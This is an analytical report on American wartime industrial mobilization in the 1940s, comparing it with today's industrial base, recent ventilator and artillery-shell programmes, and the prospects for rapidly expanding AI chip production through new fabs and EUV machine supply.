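Companies kept machine tools idle, or used them for less important work, while other war plants waited for them. This made sense for each company, since one that gave up a spare lathe might wait a year to replace it. The Ordnance Department set up district panels to look for underused machines, but hoarding made the search difficult.

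The DPC's remedy was more effective. Besides paying for tools to equip new plants, it ordered a surplus pool in advance, from which it could supply whichever contractors needed them. Toolmakers no longer had to worry about cancelled orders, because the government would own any surplus, and contractors could get tools without placing a new order and waiting six to twelve months. The DPC made its first large purchase, of $235 million, in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.361 billion in 1942.

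Wanek judges that this spending dealt effectively with the bottleneck, though Chrysler's shortage in Chicago suggests that some plants still waited a long time. The first large order also came a year after Roosevelt's speech, so part of the delay in equipping factories was avoidable. Complicated machines took time to build, but the government could have ordered common types before it knew which factories would use them. In an AI buildup, the closest counterpart would be chip-making equipment.

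### Steel alloys and tank tracks

Metal shortages slowed production in 1942, though they had eased by the time the Controlled Materials Plan took effect. About nine tenths of the parts in a tank used high-grade steel, strengthened with alloying metals such as nickel. The car industry had taken 18 percent of the country's steel in 1939. As restrictions on car production approached in 1941, carmakers tried to increase output, and steel companies hurried deliveries to them.

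After Pearl Harbor the steel industry also lost major foreign suppliers of alloying materials. The Ordnance Department changed the composition of many tank parts to use less of these materials, and Wanek finds that this did little harm to the armour or to the reliability of other parts. Substitution could not solve every shortage, and Wanek reports that in November 1942 a lack of steel tracks kept more than 10,000 tanks from being finished on time. That number seems high, since it equals almost five months of production at the year's average rate, but a shortage of one component clearly could hold up a nearly complete weapon.

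### How experience reduced the work

Even a factory with enough tools and metal took time to reach its full rate, because its workers and managers had to learn the job. Engineers had noticed before the war that aircraft production followed a learning curve, in which the labour hours needed per unit fall by a fixed share each time the total number a company has built doubles.

An "80 percent curve" means that each doubling reduces the hours to 80 percent of their previous level. If the first unit takes *h* hours, the *n*th takes *h* × *n*^(−0.322), where the exponent is the logarithm of 0.8 to base 2. For a first aircraft that takes 100,000 hours, the curve gives these figures:

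| Aircraft | Hours of labour | Reduction from the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 | – |
| 2nd | 80,000 | 20 percent |
| 4th | 64,000 | 36 percent |
| 10th | 47,700 | 52 percent |
| 100th | 22,700 | 77 percent |
| 1,000th | 10,800 | 89 percent |

A tenfold increase in cumulative output cuts the labor hours per aircraft by about 52 percent, so the same workforce can build slightly more than twice as many aircraft in a month. But each doubling of cumulative output requires twice as many aircraft as the last, so learning helps a new factory most in its early months. Learning is one reason an aircraft plant's output kept rising for about a year after its first delivery.

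Some of the learning was practical. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite interviews in which former shipyard workers described using standard templates to cut parts for destroyers. A yard had to make each template only once and could then use it to save time on every ship of the same design.

Costs may fall along the curve because a factory has made more units, or because better tools and materials become available over time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used an exceptionally large collection of wartime data to separate the two effects, and found that production experience and outside technical progress contributed about equally. If that split applied to the 52 percent reduction in the example, experience alone would have cut hours by about 31 percent, with technical progress accounting for the rest. A forecaster who attributed the whole reduction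 to experience would overestimate the savings from larger orders.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The government wanted aircraft quickly, so it had good reason to send orders to the plants that were already improving fastest. Those plants would then have had both the largest output and the highest productivity, even if the extra orders had taught them nothing. Consistent with this, Ilzetzki found that production lines with more accumulated experience had already been more productive than others during the previous twelve months.

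Ilzetzki used monthly reports that every aircraft manufacturer had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. Each plant reported the hours of labour in the last plane it delivered that month, including subcontractors' work, as well as its floor space, shifts and working hours. Ilzetzki used these figures to calculate total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The measure counts aircraft rather than dollars, so price changes do not distort it.

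To isolate the effect of demand, Ilzetzki needed changes in orders that did not depend on how well a particular plant was doing. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each production line's output from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, excluding the line itself. Economists call this predictor an instrument. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, a German city beyond the range of escort fighters. Commanders concluded that bombers needed escorts, so fighter factories received more orders whether or not they were efficient.

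Ilzetzki assumes that strategy decided the mix of aircraft types, and supports this with wartime reports from the agencies that set the schedules. If officials had favoured fighters because fighter plants in general were about to become more productive, the estimate would be too high. The estimate also leaves out anything that all plants learned from one another, which would make it too low.

Ilzetzki found that a 1 percent increase in demand raised a plant's total factor productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Experience and current output rise together, so the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of having made more aircraft from the effect of making them on a larger scale.

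Productivity rose most at plants that were short of capacity. Ilzetzki used the number and size of shifts to measure how heavily plants used their buildings and equipment early in the war. After the same increase in demand, output per hour rose about 60 percent more at the heavily used plants than at the others, and total factor productivity rose about twice as much. The pattern was similar for plants with long working hours and for plants in areas short of labour.

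Cost is the likely reason. A factory with one shift can fill a larger order by adding a second, with little need to change anything else. Once a factory is running day and night, extra hours are expensive or impossible, so it gains much more from reorganising the work. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". The busier plants subcontracted more work when demand rose, and absenteeism increased less there than at other plants. Ilzetzki also found suggestive evidence that they were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods.

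The busier plants were older on average, but Ilzetzki found that age did not explain the difference. Some other characteristic still might, because the government did not choose at random which plants would be short of capacity. All these plants were also busy by peacetime standards. The result does not mean that a government can speed up production simply by refusing to build factories.

Labour, floor space and productivity all contributed to the growth in aircraft output. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of planes grew about 3.5-fold. Measured by number of planes, extra labour and space account for roughly three quarters of the growth in output. Measured by weight, productivity rose by about 250 percent and accounts for more than half of the growth. On either measure, aircraft makers could not have reached the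 output of 1944 by learning alone.

### Did mobilization make industry less productive?

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), the economic historian Field draws a very different conclusion from data on manufacturing as a whole. He estimates that total factor productivity, which had grown by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or by almost a fifth in all. Over the whole period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4 percent a year.

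Field attributes the decline in productivity mainly to the sudden change in what factories made. A company that knew how to make cars had to learn to make tanks or aircraft, then change back after the war. During the war, shortages, hoarding and interrupted production wasted labour and machines, and speed mattered more to the government than efficiency. Total output could still rise steeply because the country put far more people and equipment to work.

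Field uses an imaginary bomber industry to show how every product can become cheaper while productivity falls. The industry makes B-24s, and each one costs less as the industry gains experience. It then retools for the larger B-29, which is expensive at first but also becomes cheaper. Costs are falling almost all the time, but whether productivity is higher at the end than at the start depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth.

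A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24 on average, so the government got the same value for its money only if a B-29 was worth three B-24s. If it was worth two, the government was paying 50 percent more for the same value. No market price could show what a B-29 was worth, because the government was the only buyer. Field notes that wartime officials had so little data that they assumed munitions prices were flat.

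Field therefore puts more trust in comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods. This avoids the problem of pricing bombers, but it is weaker evidence of how well factories worked in 1943. It also includes the cost of converting back after the war and of specialised equipment that was no longer useful. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument.

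The two findings are compatible, because Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with one another and Field compares all of manufacturing with its own past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker who makes $100 of car parts a day moves to an aircraft plant, produces $50 of output a day at first, and reaches $80 after a year. Productivity at the aircraft plant has risen 60 percent, but the worker still produces a fifth less than before the war. This pattern fits Kuznets's estimate that war industries in the first half of 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries in 1939, although he had to rely on a good deal of conjecture.

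Field and Ilzetzki disagree mainly about how long the gains lasted. Field argues that most wartime learning applied to particular weapons and lost its value when production stopped. Ilzetzki found that plants with heavy wartime use and large total output obtained more patents over the following decade. Patents are only indirect evidence of productivity, and aircraft makers, unlike tank plants run by car companies, stayed in the same business after the war. In a forecast of how fast a converted industry can expand, Field's argument affects the estimate of initial productivity, while Ilzetzki's affects the estimate of how quickly it improves. The first units from a converted factory are likely to take far more labour than its old product did, and a forecaster who applies a learning curve without that initial loss will predict too much output in the first year.

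## How much of that industrial base does the United States have now?

In 1940 the United States had more factories, tools and industrial workers to turn to a new task than any other country. Today it is the second-largest manufacturer, after China. Its factories produce more than they did in 1940 by most measures, but they account for a much smaller share of world industry and of the American economy.

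| Measure | Around 1940 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world manufacturing | about 32 percent | about 17 percent (2023) |
| Manufacturing's share of non-farm jobs | just under a third | about 8 percent (2025) |
| Steel output | 61 million tonnes | about 80 million tonnes (2024) |
| Cars and trucks built | 4.5 million | 10.6 million (2024) |
| Machine tool output, in 2024 prices | about $10 billion | roughly $7 billion (2023) |

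China now accounts for close to 30 percent of world manufacturing.

The prewar share is a League of Nations estimate for 1936 to 1938, when many American factories stood idle. The League's estimate for the late 1920s was about 42 percent, so the later figure understates what the country could make. The machine tool figures are the roughest in the table, because adjusting for general inflation doesn't account for how much better the machines have become.

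Despite its smaller share, American manufacturing produces roughly ten times as much as it did in 1940, according to the Federal Reserve's index. Steel output has grown by only about 30 percent, and vehicle output has a little more than doubled. The index has risen more because it also counts improvements in quality and the growth of industries such as electronics and medicines. The number of factory workers has also risen, from 10 or 11 million in 1940 to about 12.7 million.

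Production volume is a better guide than share of world output to how much a government could redirect. Share matters more in a contest with China, or where American factories rely on foreign suppliers. The United States made five of every eight cars in the world in 1938, and today it makes about one in nine vehicles. A government that converted the whole industry could still redirect the production of more than twice as many vehicles as in 1940, but many of the parts would come from abroad.

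Machine tools are the most worrying item in the table because they were the clearest physical limit on the wartime programme. Reserves of raw materials are also thin. Wanek cites a 2023 assessment that found that the National Defense Stockpile, the government's emergency reserve, was $14.83 billion short across 88 materials. Adjusted for inflation, the stockpile's funding that year was 80 percent of the 1940 level and 22 percent of the 1941 level.

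### An economy with little slack

An economy's slack is the workers and equipment it could employ but doesn't. In 1940 eight million Americans were unemployed, almost 15 percent of the labour force, or closer to 10 percent if people on government relief projects are counted as employed. At the end of 2025 about 7.5 million were unemployed, but they made up only about 4.5 percent of a labour force three times as large. The wartime economy could also draw on women who had not been in paid work, since only about 28 percent of women were in the labour force in 1940, compared with about 57 percent now.

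Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has 100 workers and a new arms programme needs 20 of them. If 15 are unemployed, the programme can hire all 15 and take five from civilian work, which shrinks from 85 workers to 80, or by 6 percent. If only four are unemployed, it has to take 16 from civilian work, which shrinks from 96 workers to 80, or by 17 percent. Both percentages are optimistic because they assume that every unemployed person can do the new job.

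The United States seems to have more spare factory capacity than spare labour. American manufacturers were using about 76 percent of their capacity at the end of 2025, slightly less than the long-run average. (No official series of this kind goes back to 1940.) But the Federal Reserve's definition of capacity assumes that a factory can get the workers and materials it needs, and that assumption would be doubtful in a rapid national buildup. Wanek reports that large defence contractors already struggle to recruit, because technology companies compete for the same people, many employees leave and the workforce is ageing.

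Without idle workers and factories to draw on, a government has to decide what the country will give up. A large building programme would take electricians from housing and the power grid, and steel from cars and commercial buildings. The government could force this shift with curtailment orders, as it did in 1942, or let higher prices and taxes bring it about. During the war Americans made far more arms and still consumed more civilian goods, but a modern government attempting something on that scale should expect civilian consumption to fall.

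Slack in the economy reduced the burden of the wartime expansion on civilians, but the expansion still took time. New workers had never built aircraft or radar parts, and training them became as severe a bottleneck as materials, according to *Wartime Lessons for Industrial Mobilization in a Time of Pandemic* (Biddle and Biddle, 2020).

### Ventilators in 2020

Biddle and Biddle wrote in April 2020, when many Americans wanted car companies to repeat their wartime feats by making medical equipment. AutoGuide's *U.S. Government Allegedly Asks Automakers To Build Weapons, Not Cars* reports that General Motors and Ford worked with medical suppliers to make ventilators. General Motors joined the manufacturer Ventec and used a components plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Between April and the end of August, it delivered the 30,000 ventilators in its federal contract. Ford and GE Healthcare made 50,000 at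 a Ford components plant in Michigan over about the same period, though Ford had hoped to reach that number by early July.

This was real conversion, in existing buildings, and it took about five months from decision to completed order. But conditions were unusually favourable. Ventilators are small, and both companies used medical firms' existing designs. The pandemic had also shut the car plants, so for a few weeks Ford and General Motors had idle workers, engineers and purchasing staff, and they gave up almost no car production to do the work. The industry had no such slack in 1941, when car sales were booming. The total of 80,000 machines was also tiny compared with the industry's normal output.

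### Artillery shells since 2022

The American effort to make more artillery shells is a harder test because it has lasted years and depended on heavy industry. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army set out to raise its output of 155 mm shells, its standard artillery round, about sevenfold.

| Date | Shells a month | Army's target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | about 14,000 | – |
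| Second half of 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000 (original deadline October 2025) |

Army officials were optimistic throughout. The U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* gave an interim target of 60,000 shells a month by the following summer, which the Army missed. In June 2025, the Army's armaments chief still expected to reach 100,000 a month only a few months late, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Weeks later, Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed* (2025) reported that output had not risen for almost a year.

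The Pentagon's inspector general examined the programme in July 2026 in *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). One set of factories makes the steel body of a shell and another packs it with explosive. The inspector general found that the metal parts were the limiting factor (quoted in Army Times, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each metal parts plant.

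| Plant | Planned parts a month | Parts a month in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

These plants together made about 46,000 shell bodies. The official total is 36,000, exactly what the two Pennsylvania plants made, so it may leave out the Canadian one. On either count, the Army was far short of its target five months after the original deadline.

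American monthly shell output grew from 14,000 in February 2022 to 36,000 in March 2026, an average factor of about 1.26 a year, or a doubling every three years. If the March 2026 figure is taken as 46,000, the factor is 1.34. Epoch AI gives a factor of 1.7 for American and European shells together. All three rates are well below that of American fighter production after 1940, which grew 2.8-fold a year.

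Most of the shortfall in shells comes from old or untried equipment. General Dynamics, which operates the Scranton plant, had trouble upgrading the machinery there. Its new plant at Mesquite cost the Army $469 million. The Army knew the production process was unproven when it signed the contract in late 2022, but went ahead because the equipment was already available and General Dynamics could adapt it. The company missed its first milestones within seven months. The plant opened in 2024, and in August 2025 the Army ordered the company to stop work while they tried to resolve the problems.

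By March 2026, more than three years after the contract, Mesquite had not made one shell body that met the specification. Willow Run, which the Army Air Forces considered late, was close to its best month at the same age. The Army now plans on 20,000 parts a month from Mesquite instead of 30,000, and hopes other suppliers will provide another 9,000 by December 2028. The inspector general noted that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would reach even the lower rate.

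The shell programme shows what the United States can do with moderate urgency, not in an all-out war. According to Vandiver (2026), the Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025, or about $1.25 billion a year, a very small part of the defence budget. Nobody closed a civilian industry to free workers for it. As in 1940, ammunition production relied on enlarged and newly built plants rather than converted ones. Still, more money alone would not have made Mesquite's machines work, and a forecaster should allow for some new plants failing outright.

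Missile production starts from a much lower rate. Lockheed Martin (2026) signed an agreement in January to raise its annual capacity for the newest Patriot missile interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. If the increase takes the full seven years, capacity will grow by an average of about 19 percent a year.

### How long does a modern factory take?

Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes two years or more to build in most Western countries. In China, it usually takes ten to twelve months and sometimes only six to nine. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. American builders were probably faster in the 1940s than they are now, since a new aircraft assembly plant took an average of 18 months then from the start of construction to its first acceptable plane.

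Converting a car plant could avoid much of the Western delay. Epoch AI estimates that an American company can completely retool an assembly plant in six to ten months. It gives the example of Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where it puts the conversion from petrol to electric vehicles at eight to ten months. That figure looks like a planned time rather than an actual one, because Ford stopped making the old models there only in December 2025 and was still converting the plant when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

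If Ford keeps to that schedule, converting the plant will have taken at least 14 months less than building a new one. However, Louisville will still make vehicles, with much the same body shops, paint shops and suppliers, and Ford had time to design the new model and order its tools before it stopped the line. A company asked to make an unfamiliar product would have to do that work first. The eight to ten months also exclude the time needed to reach full production after the plant reopens. In the 1940s, full production came about a year after the first aircraft.

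General Motors recently delivered the first units of a military part much faster than that. Stone (2026) reports in *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* that GM's defence division delivered its first housings for Patriot interceptors on 28 August 2026, 22 days after signing the contract. Lockheed Martin said such parts traditionally take months or years, but did not say how many housings arrived. The companies had also announced their partnership in June, so they had at least two months to prepare. The 22 days cover only the time to first delivery, and nobody has published how long it took to reach steady production.

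### Asking Detroit again

The Patriot contract came out of a wider attempt to bring carmakers back into arms production, which a Pentagon official confirmed to Fox Business in April 2026 (*Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push*). Defence officials had talked to executives at General Motors, Ford, GE Aerospace and the vehicle maker Oshkosh. According to Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026), they asked whether the companies could shift rapidly to defence work if the usual contractors needed support, and what stood in the way, including bidding and contract rules.

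By November the talks had turned to drones, and the Pentagon was reportedly in preliminary discussions with General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Magna (Betz, 2026). Ford also confirmed that it had discussed military vehicles and other defence products with the Pentagon (Gomes, 2026).

*Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026) reports that the carmakers would supply drone parts and leave assembly to others. Pentagon officials had concluded that American drone companies lacked the experience and capacity to make parts in the quantities the military wanted. As of late November, no company had signed a drone contract. The carmakers worried about their reputations, low profit margins and whether orders would last. To reassure them, the Pentagon combined several services' drone programmes into larger potential contracts. It thinks the market could reach $30 billion.

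This division of work resembles the original bomber plan of October 1940, and the companies worry about demand, as carmakers did then. In 1940 and 1941 the government overcame those worries by paying for plants and tools, and then by banning car production. The Pentagon has so far offered companies a chance of large orders.

The Pentagon also has trouble specifying what it needs. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no "overarching plan" linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Civilian agencies had the same complaint about the armed services in 1940 and 1941. Without defined orders, a carmaker has little reason to keep a production line ready.

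### A reserve of civilian factories

A proposed Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network would make such arrangements before a war. The government would certify commercial factories to make military goods and could call on them in an emergency. The idea came from a study that Michael Bloomberg commissioned, and in June 2025 the defence panel of the House Appropriations Committee proposed $131 million to set up the network.

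Wanek wants the Pentagon to write a separate conversion plan with each company. The plan would record which production lines the company could use, what tools and training it lacked, how much of its supply chain was overseas, and how much civilian production it would have to give up. The government would audit the companies regularly and reward them with tax credits, grants or cheap loans. It could test them with small orders, such as spare parts for Ukrainian equipment, under flexible contracts that Wanek compares to the educational orders of 1938.

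Companies in the network could make simple goods such as trucks, small drones and medical supplies on their own. For missiles, ships and fighter aircraft, they would mostly supply parts to the established contractors. Wanek doubts that converted lines alone could produce many modern weapons, because they are more complex, need more specialised skills and depend on suppliers around the world. The most realistic approach may therefore still be the wartime one of assembling complex weapons in dedicated plants with parts bought from converted plants.

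An apparently simpler alternative is to enlarge today's defence contractors, which hardly existed as a separate industry in 1940. Wanek objects that taxpayers would have to pay for factories that stood idle in peacetime, and that an enemy could more easily disrupt production concentrated in a few companies. A reserve factory covers its costs in peacetime by selling to civilian customers. It could also train its workers in both kinds of production, which would ease the shortage of skilled labour, though workers who switch to weapons would still stop making civilian products.

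Wanek considers $131 million too little to make a lasting difference to capacity. That sum is less than a third of what the Army paid for the Mesquite plant. The $32.5 million that Congress added to the educational orders after the invasion of Poland would be worth more than $700 million today. Wanek does not offer a better figure, and says researchers still need to work out what a useful network would cost and whether it would be worth the money.

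### Has the base eroded too far?

Hacker (2025) writes in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet* that the conditions behind the wartime achievement are "long gone". The United States trails China in manufacturing and raw materials, and American factories, including weapons factories, depend partly on Chinese suppliers. A few large contractors design advanced weapons to be built through supply chains that cross many borders and hold little stock. An enemy could also attack American factories and power stations, which was hardly possible in 1942.

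The shell programme supports this pessimistic reading, since a shell is one of the simplest weapons the Army buys. But Hacker also says it is unclear how much the decline of manufacturing would slow a mobilization, and thinks the country still has significant commercial capacity it could use for defence. The output figures support this for vehicles, at least, since a country that builds more than ten million a year has plenty of presses, welding lines, engineers and parts makers.

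Better planning could make up for some of what the country has lost. Biddle and Biddle note that officials in the 1940s worked with slide rules and typewriters, and modern computers are far better at coordinating complicated production. If companies shared their data, modern software could quickly catch the kind of outdated stock figures and mismatched schedules that hampered the War Production Board in 1942. But software could not have decided how many tanks the Army needed or made the services accept a smaller programme, and it cannot give the Pentagon the munitions plan it now lacks.

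Optimists also point to allies. Hacker argues that the United States and its closest allies together rival China on many economic measures, and notes that the Pentagon has already arranged to produce missiles jointly with Japan and Australia. But in 2024 the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea together made about 360 million tonnes of steel, while China made about a billion. An ally can still be an important source of a particular part. In March 2026 the Canadian plant at Ingersoll made more than a fifth of the Army's shell bodies, while the new plant in Texas made none.

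Foreign suppliers are less secure than American factories were in 1940, because the American government cannot direct them and may not be able to reach them in a war. Shell bodies from Ontario can cross the border by truck, but parts from Japan have to cross the Pacific. Hacker warns that a production plan relying on distant partners also needs a military plan to keep the ships moving.

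## Can chip production be expanded as tank and aircraft production was?

A government that wanted more AI chips in December 2026 could get some within a year by taking capacity from chips for phones and PCs. But a new fab (a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers) ordered that month would probably not reach full output before 2030. In 1940 Chrysler could fill its tank plant with types of lathe and drill that many American industries already used. The equipment for making AI chips comes from a few specialised firms, many of them foreign, and only one company makes the most important machine.

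### From design to server

Nvidia designs its data-centre processors but owns no chip factories. It sends each design to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms. TSMC builds up the chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it from a plate called a mask, and then etches material away or adds more. The whole process has more than a thousand steps.

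The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines. Inside each one, a laser hits droplets of molten tin to produce the light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Winston, who writes the newsletter Frontier, reports that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. A standard mirror takes months to make, and the larger ones for ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, take about a year each.

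Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor. They make ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM, then thin, stack and vertically connect them. TSMC or another firm then joins the processor and several HBM stacks into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Technicians test the chips before packaging, to avoid wasting expensive memory on a faulty processor, and test the finished unit afterwards.

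| Step | Main firms | Main locations |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany |
| Other chip-making tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Processor fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
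| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | Taiwan, other parts of Asia, United States |
| Test equipment | Advantest, Teradyne | Japan, United States |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |

A shortage at any one step limits the number of finished servers. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. Wei welcomed a rival packaging method because customers who could get their chips packaged elsewhere would buy more wafers from TSMC.

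### Car plants and older fabs

A car plant's presses, welding robots and paint shops cannot perform any step in making a chip. Cars and tanks are both made largely of machined steel, but chips are built from layers that may be only a few atoms thick, in nearly dust-free rooms, using ultrapure water and hazardous gases. A carmaker switching to chips could keep its land, power connection and perhaps some engineers, but it would have to strip the building and buy every production machine.

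Older chip fabs are a closer match for advanced chip production but still of little use. Many handle smaller wafers than advanced fabs do, and they have no EUV machines. An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs a strong floor that hardly vibrates, which most older buildings lack. Older fabs also make products the economy still needs, including the power-management chips in cars and AI servers.

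Chipmakers can convert production between neighbouring generations of chip technology. They label the generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, though the labels no longer measure any part of the chip. TSMC is converting tools in Taiwan from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one, and it can move some capacity between those two and the older 7-nanometre process. This is more like a wartime aircraft plant switching to a different plane than a car company learning to build planes. For a company outside the industry, building a fab for AI chips would be more like building the new explosives works of 1940 and 1941 than converting a truck plant.

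### How long a new fab takes

The industry site SemiWiki quotes Wei's rule of thumb that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. The total is three to five years, compared with an average of 31 months for a new aircraft assembly plant in the 1940s. A new generation of technology takes longer. TSMC says that developing its coming A14 process, building the capacity and reaching full production takes five to seven years. A government that needed chips quickly would therefore copy an existing process.

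TSMC's first Arizona fab fits this rule. The company announced it in May 2020 and, according to Focus Taiwan, began commercial production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. TSMC had struggled to find enough workers experienced in installing specialised equipment.

TSMC announced the second Arizona fab in December 2022 and first aimed to start production in 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that tools would start to arrive in the fourth quarter. By October TSMC was installing them and had brought its target for volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of that month's investor call. If TSMC meets that date, the second fab will have taken slightly longer than the first, though TSMC chose part of the wait, since it adjusts its building schedules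 to demand.

Construction appears to be faster in Taiwan. In April 2026, TSMC said it was adding a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that would start volume production in the first half of 2027 (techsoda, 2026, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*). In October it announced another there for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months away. These intervals are not fully comparable with the Arizona ones, because TSMC may have begun preparing the sites long before it announced the fabs.

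The average gap across many fabs is smaller. John VerWey of Georgetown University found in 2021 that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production in the United States, and 654 in Taiwan. But the American average had risen to 918 days for fabs built in the 2010s. Faster permits and experienced builders could save an American project months, perhaps a year, but a fab would still take longer to build than a car plant.

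A working fab also takes months to finish each wafer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, estimated in 2021 that an advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in production, and that assembly, testing and packaging can add another six. Hurrying would do little to shorten this, because the steps must be done in order and many take a fixed time.

### The supply of EUV machines

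EUV machines are the closest modern equivalent of the machine tools that delayed war plants in 1941. A machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML is close to selling out for 2027 and already has many orders for 2028.

The table below shows ASML's output of standard EUV machines. The 2025 figure comes from Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026), and the later figures follow from the plans ASML (2026) described in July.

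| Year | Machines | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | – |
| 2026 | about 65 | 1.35 |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | 1.3 |
| 2028 (under study in July) | about 110 | 1.3 |

If chip output grows 30% a year, it doubles every 32 months. American tank output doubled every five or six months after 1940, although it started from almost nothing.

ASML has been raising its plans as demand grows. In April, it expected to ship 60 standard machines in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, according to a news report copied on SemiWiki. In October, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that even the higher plans would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 30 percent increase planned for 2028. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

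ASML is also trying to build each machine faster. Assembly and testing in its clean rooms took about 22 weeks, and it wants to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by testing less and partly by converting research space to production. If clean-room space were the only limit, ASML could build about 40 percent more machines a year in the same rooms. But it would also need 40 percent more mirrors, and Zeiss takes months to make each one.

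Chip output depends on all the EUV machines in use, so it grows more slowly than ASML's sales. If chipmakers had 300 machines at the start of 2026, to take a round number, the 65 added that year would raise their capacity to print fine features by about 22 percent. Another 85 in 2027 would raise it by a further 23 percent. Software upgrades to existing machines also add capacity, and ASML's customers have been buying every upgrade they can because most take effect almost at once.

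### An order placed in December 2026

The example below follows a fab that a company orders in December 2026 for a process it already runs elsewhere. The first two steps use Wei's ranges, and the next two use the trade association's estimates, rounded to whole months. The time for assembling and installing servers is an assumption.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Finished (fast) | Finished (slow) |
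|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and equip the fab | 24 months | 36 months | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Ramp up to full production | 12 | 24 | December 2029 | December 2031 |
| Process a wafer | 3 | 5 | March 2030 | May 2032 |
| Package and test | 1 | 2 | April 2030 | July 2032 |
| Assemble and install servers | 2 | 3 | June 2030 | October 2032 |
| Total | 42 | 70 | | |

The fab's first chips could be running in servers before the ramp is complete, after 30 months in the fast case or 46 in the slow one. If Wei measures the ramp by finished wafers rather than wafers started, the totals are three to five months too long.

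The fast case's timeline is very close to that of Willow Run, which reached its best month of production 41 or 42 months after the contract. The slow case takes more than two years longer. The comparison is worse for first output, since Ford delivered a complete bomber after 18 or 19 months.

The wait for EUV machines overlaps with construction, so it adds time only if the machines arrive late. Suppose the fast-case fab needs its first EUV machines in June 2028, but ASML has no free delivery slot until June 2029. Every later date then slips by a year, and full output reaches data centres in June 2031. TSMC's finance chief said in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. A newcomer, or a government that decided suddenly, would have no delivery slots reserved.

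The example also assumes that the HBM makers and packaging plants expand in time. If they don't, the new fab will produce processors that nobody can finish.

### Taking chips from phones and PCs

Someone who takes 1942 as a model could fairly object that cars are the wrong comparison. The chip industry converts by using wafers and memory for AI instead of phones and PCs, and for some chips this is nearly as easy as switching a truck plant from civilian to army trucks.

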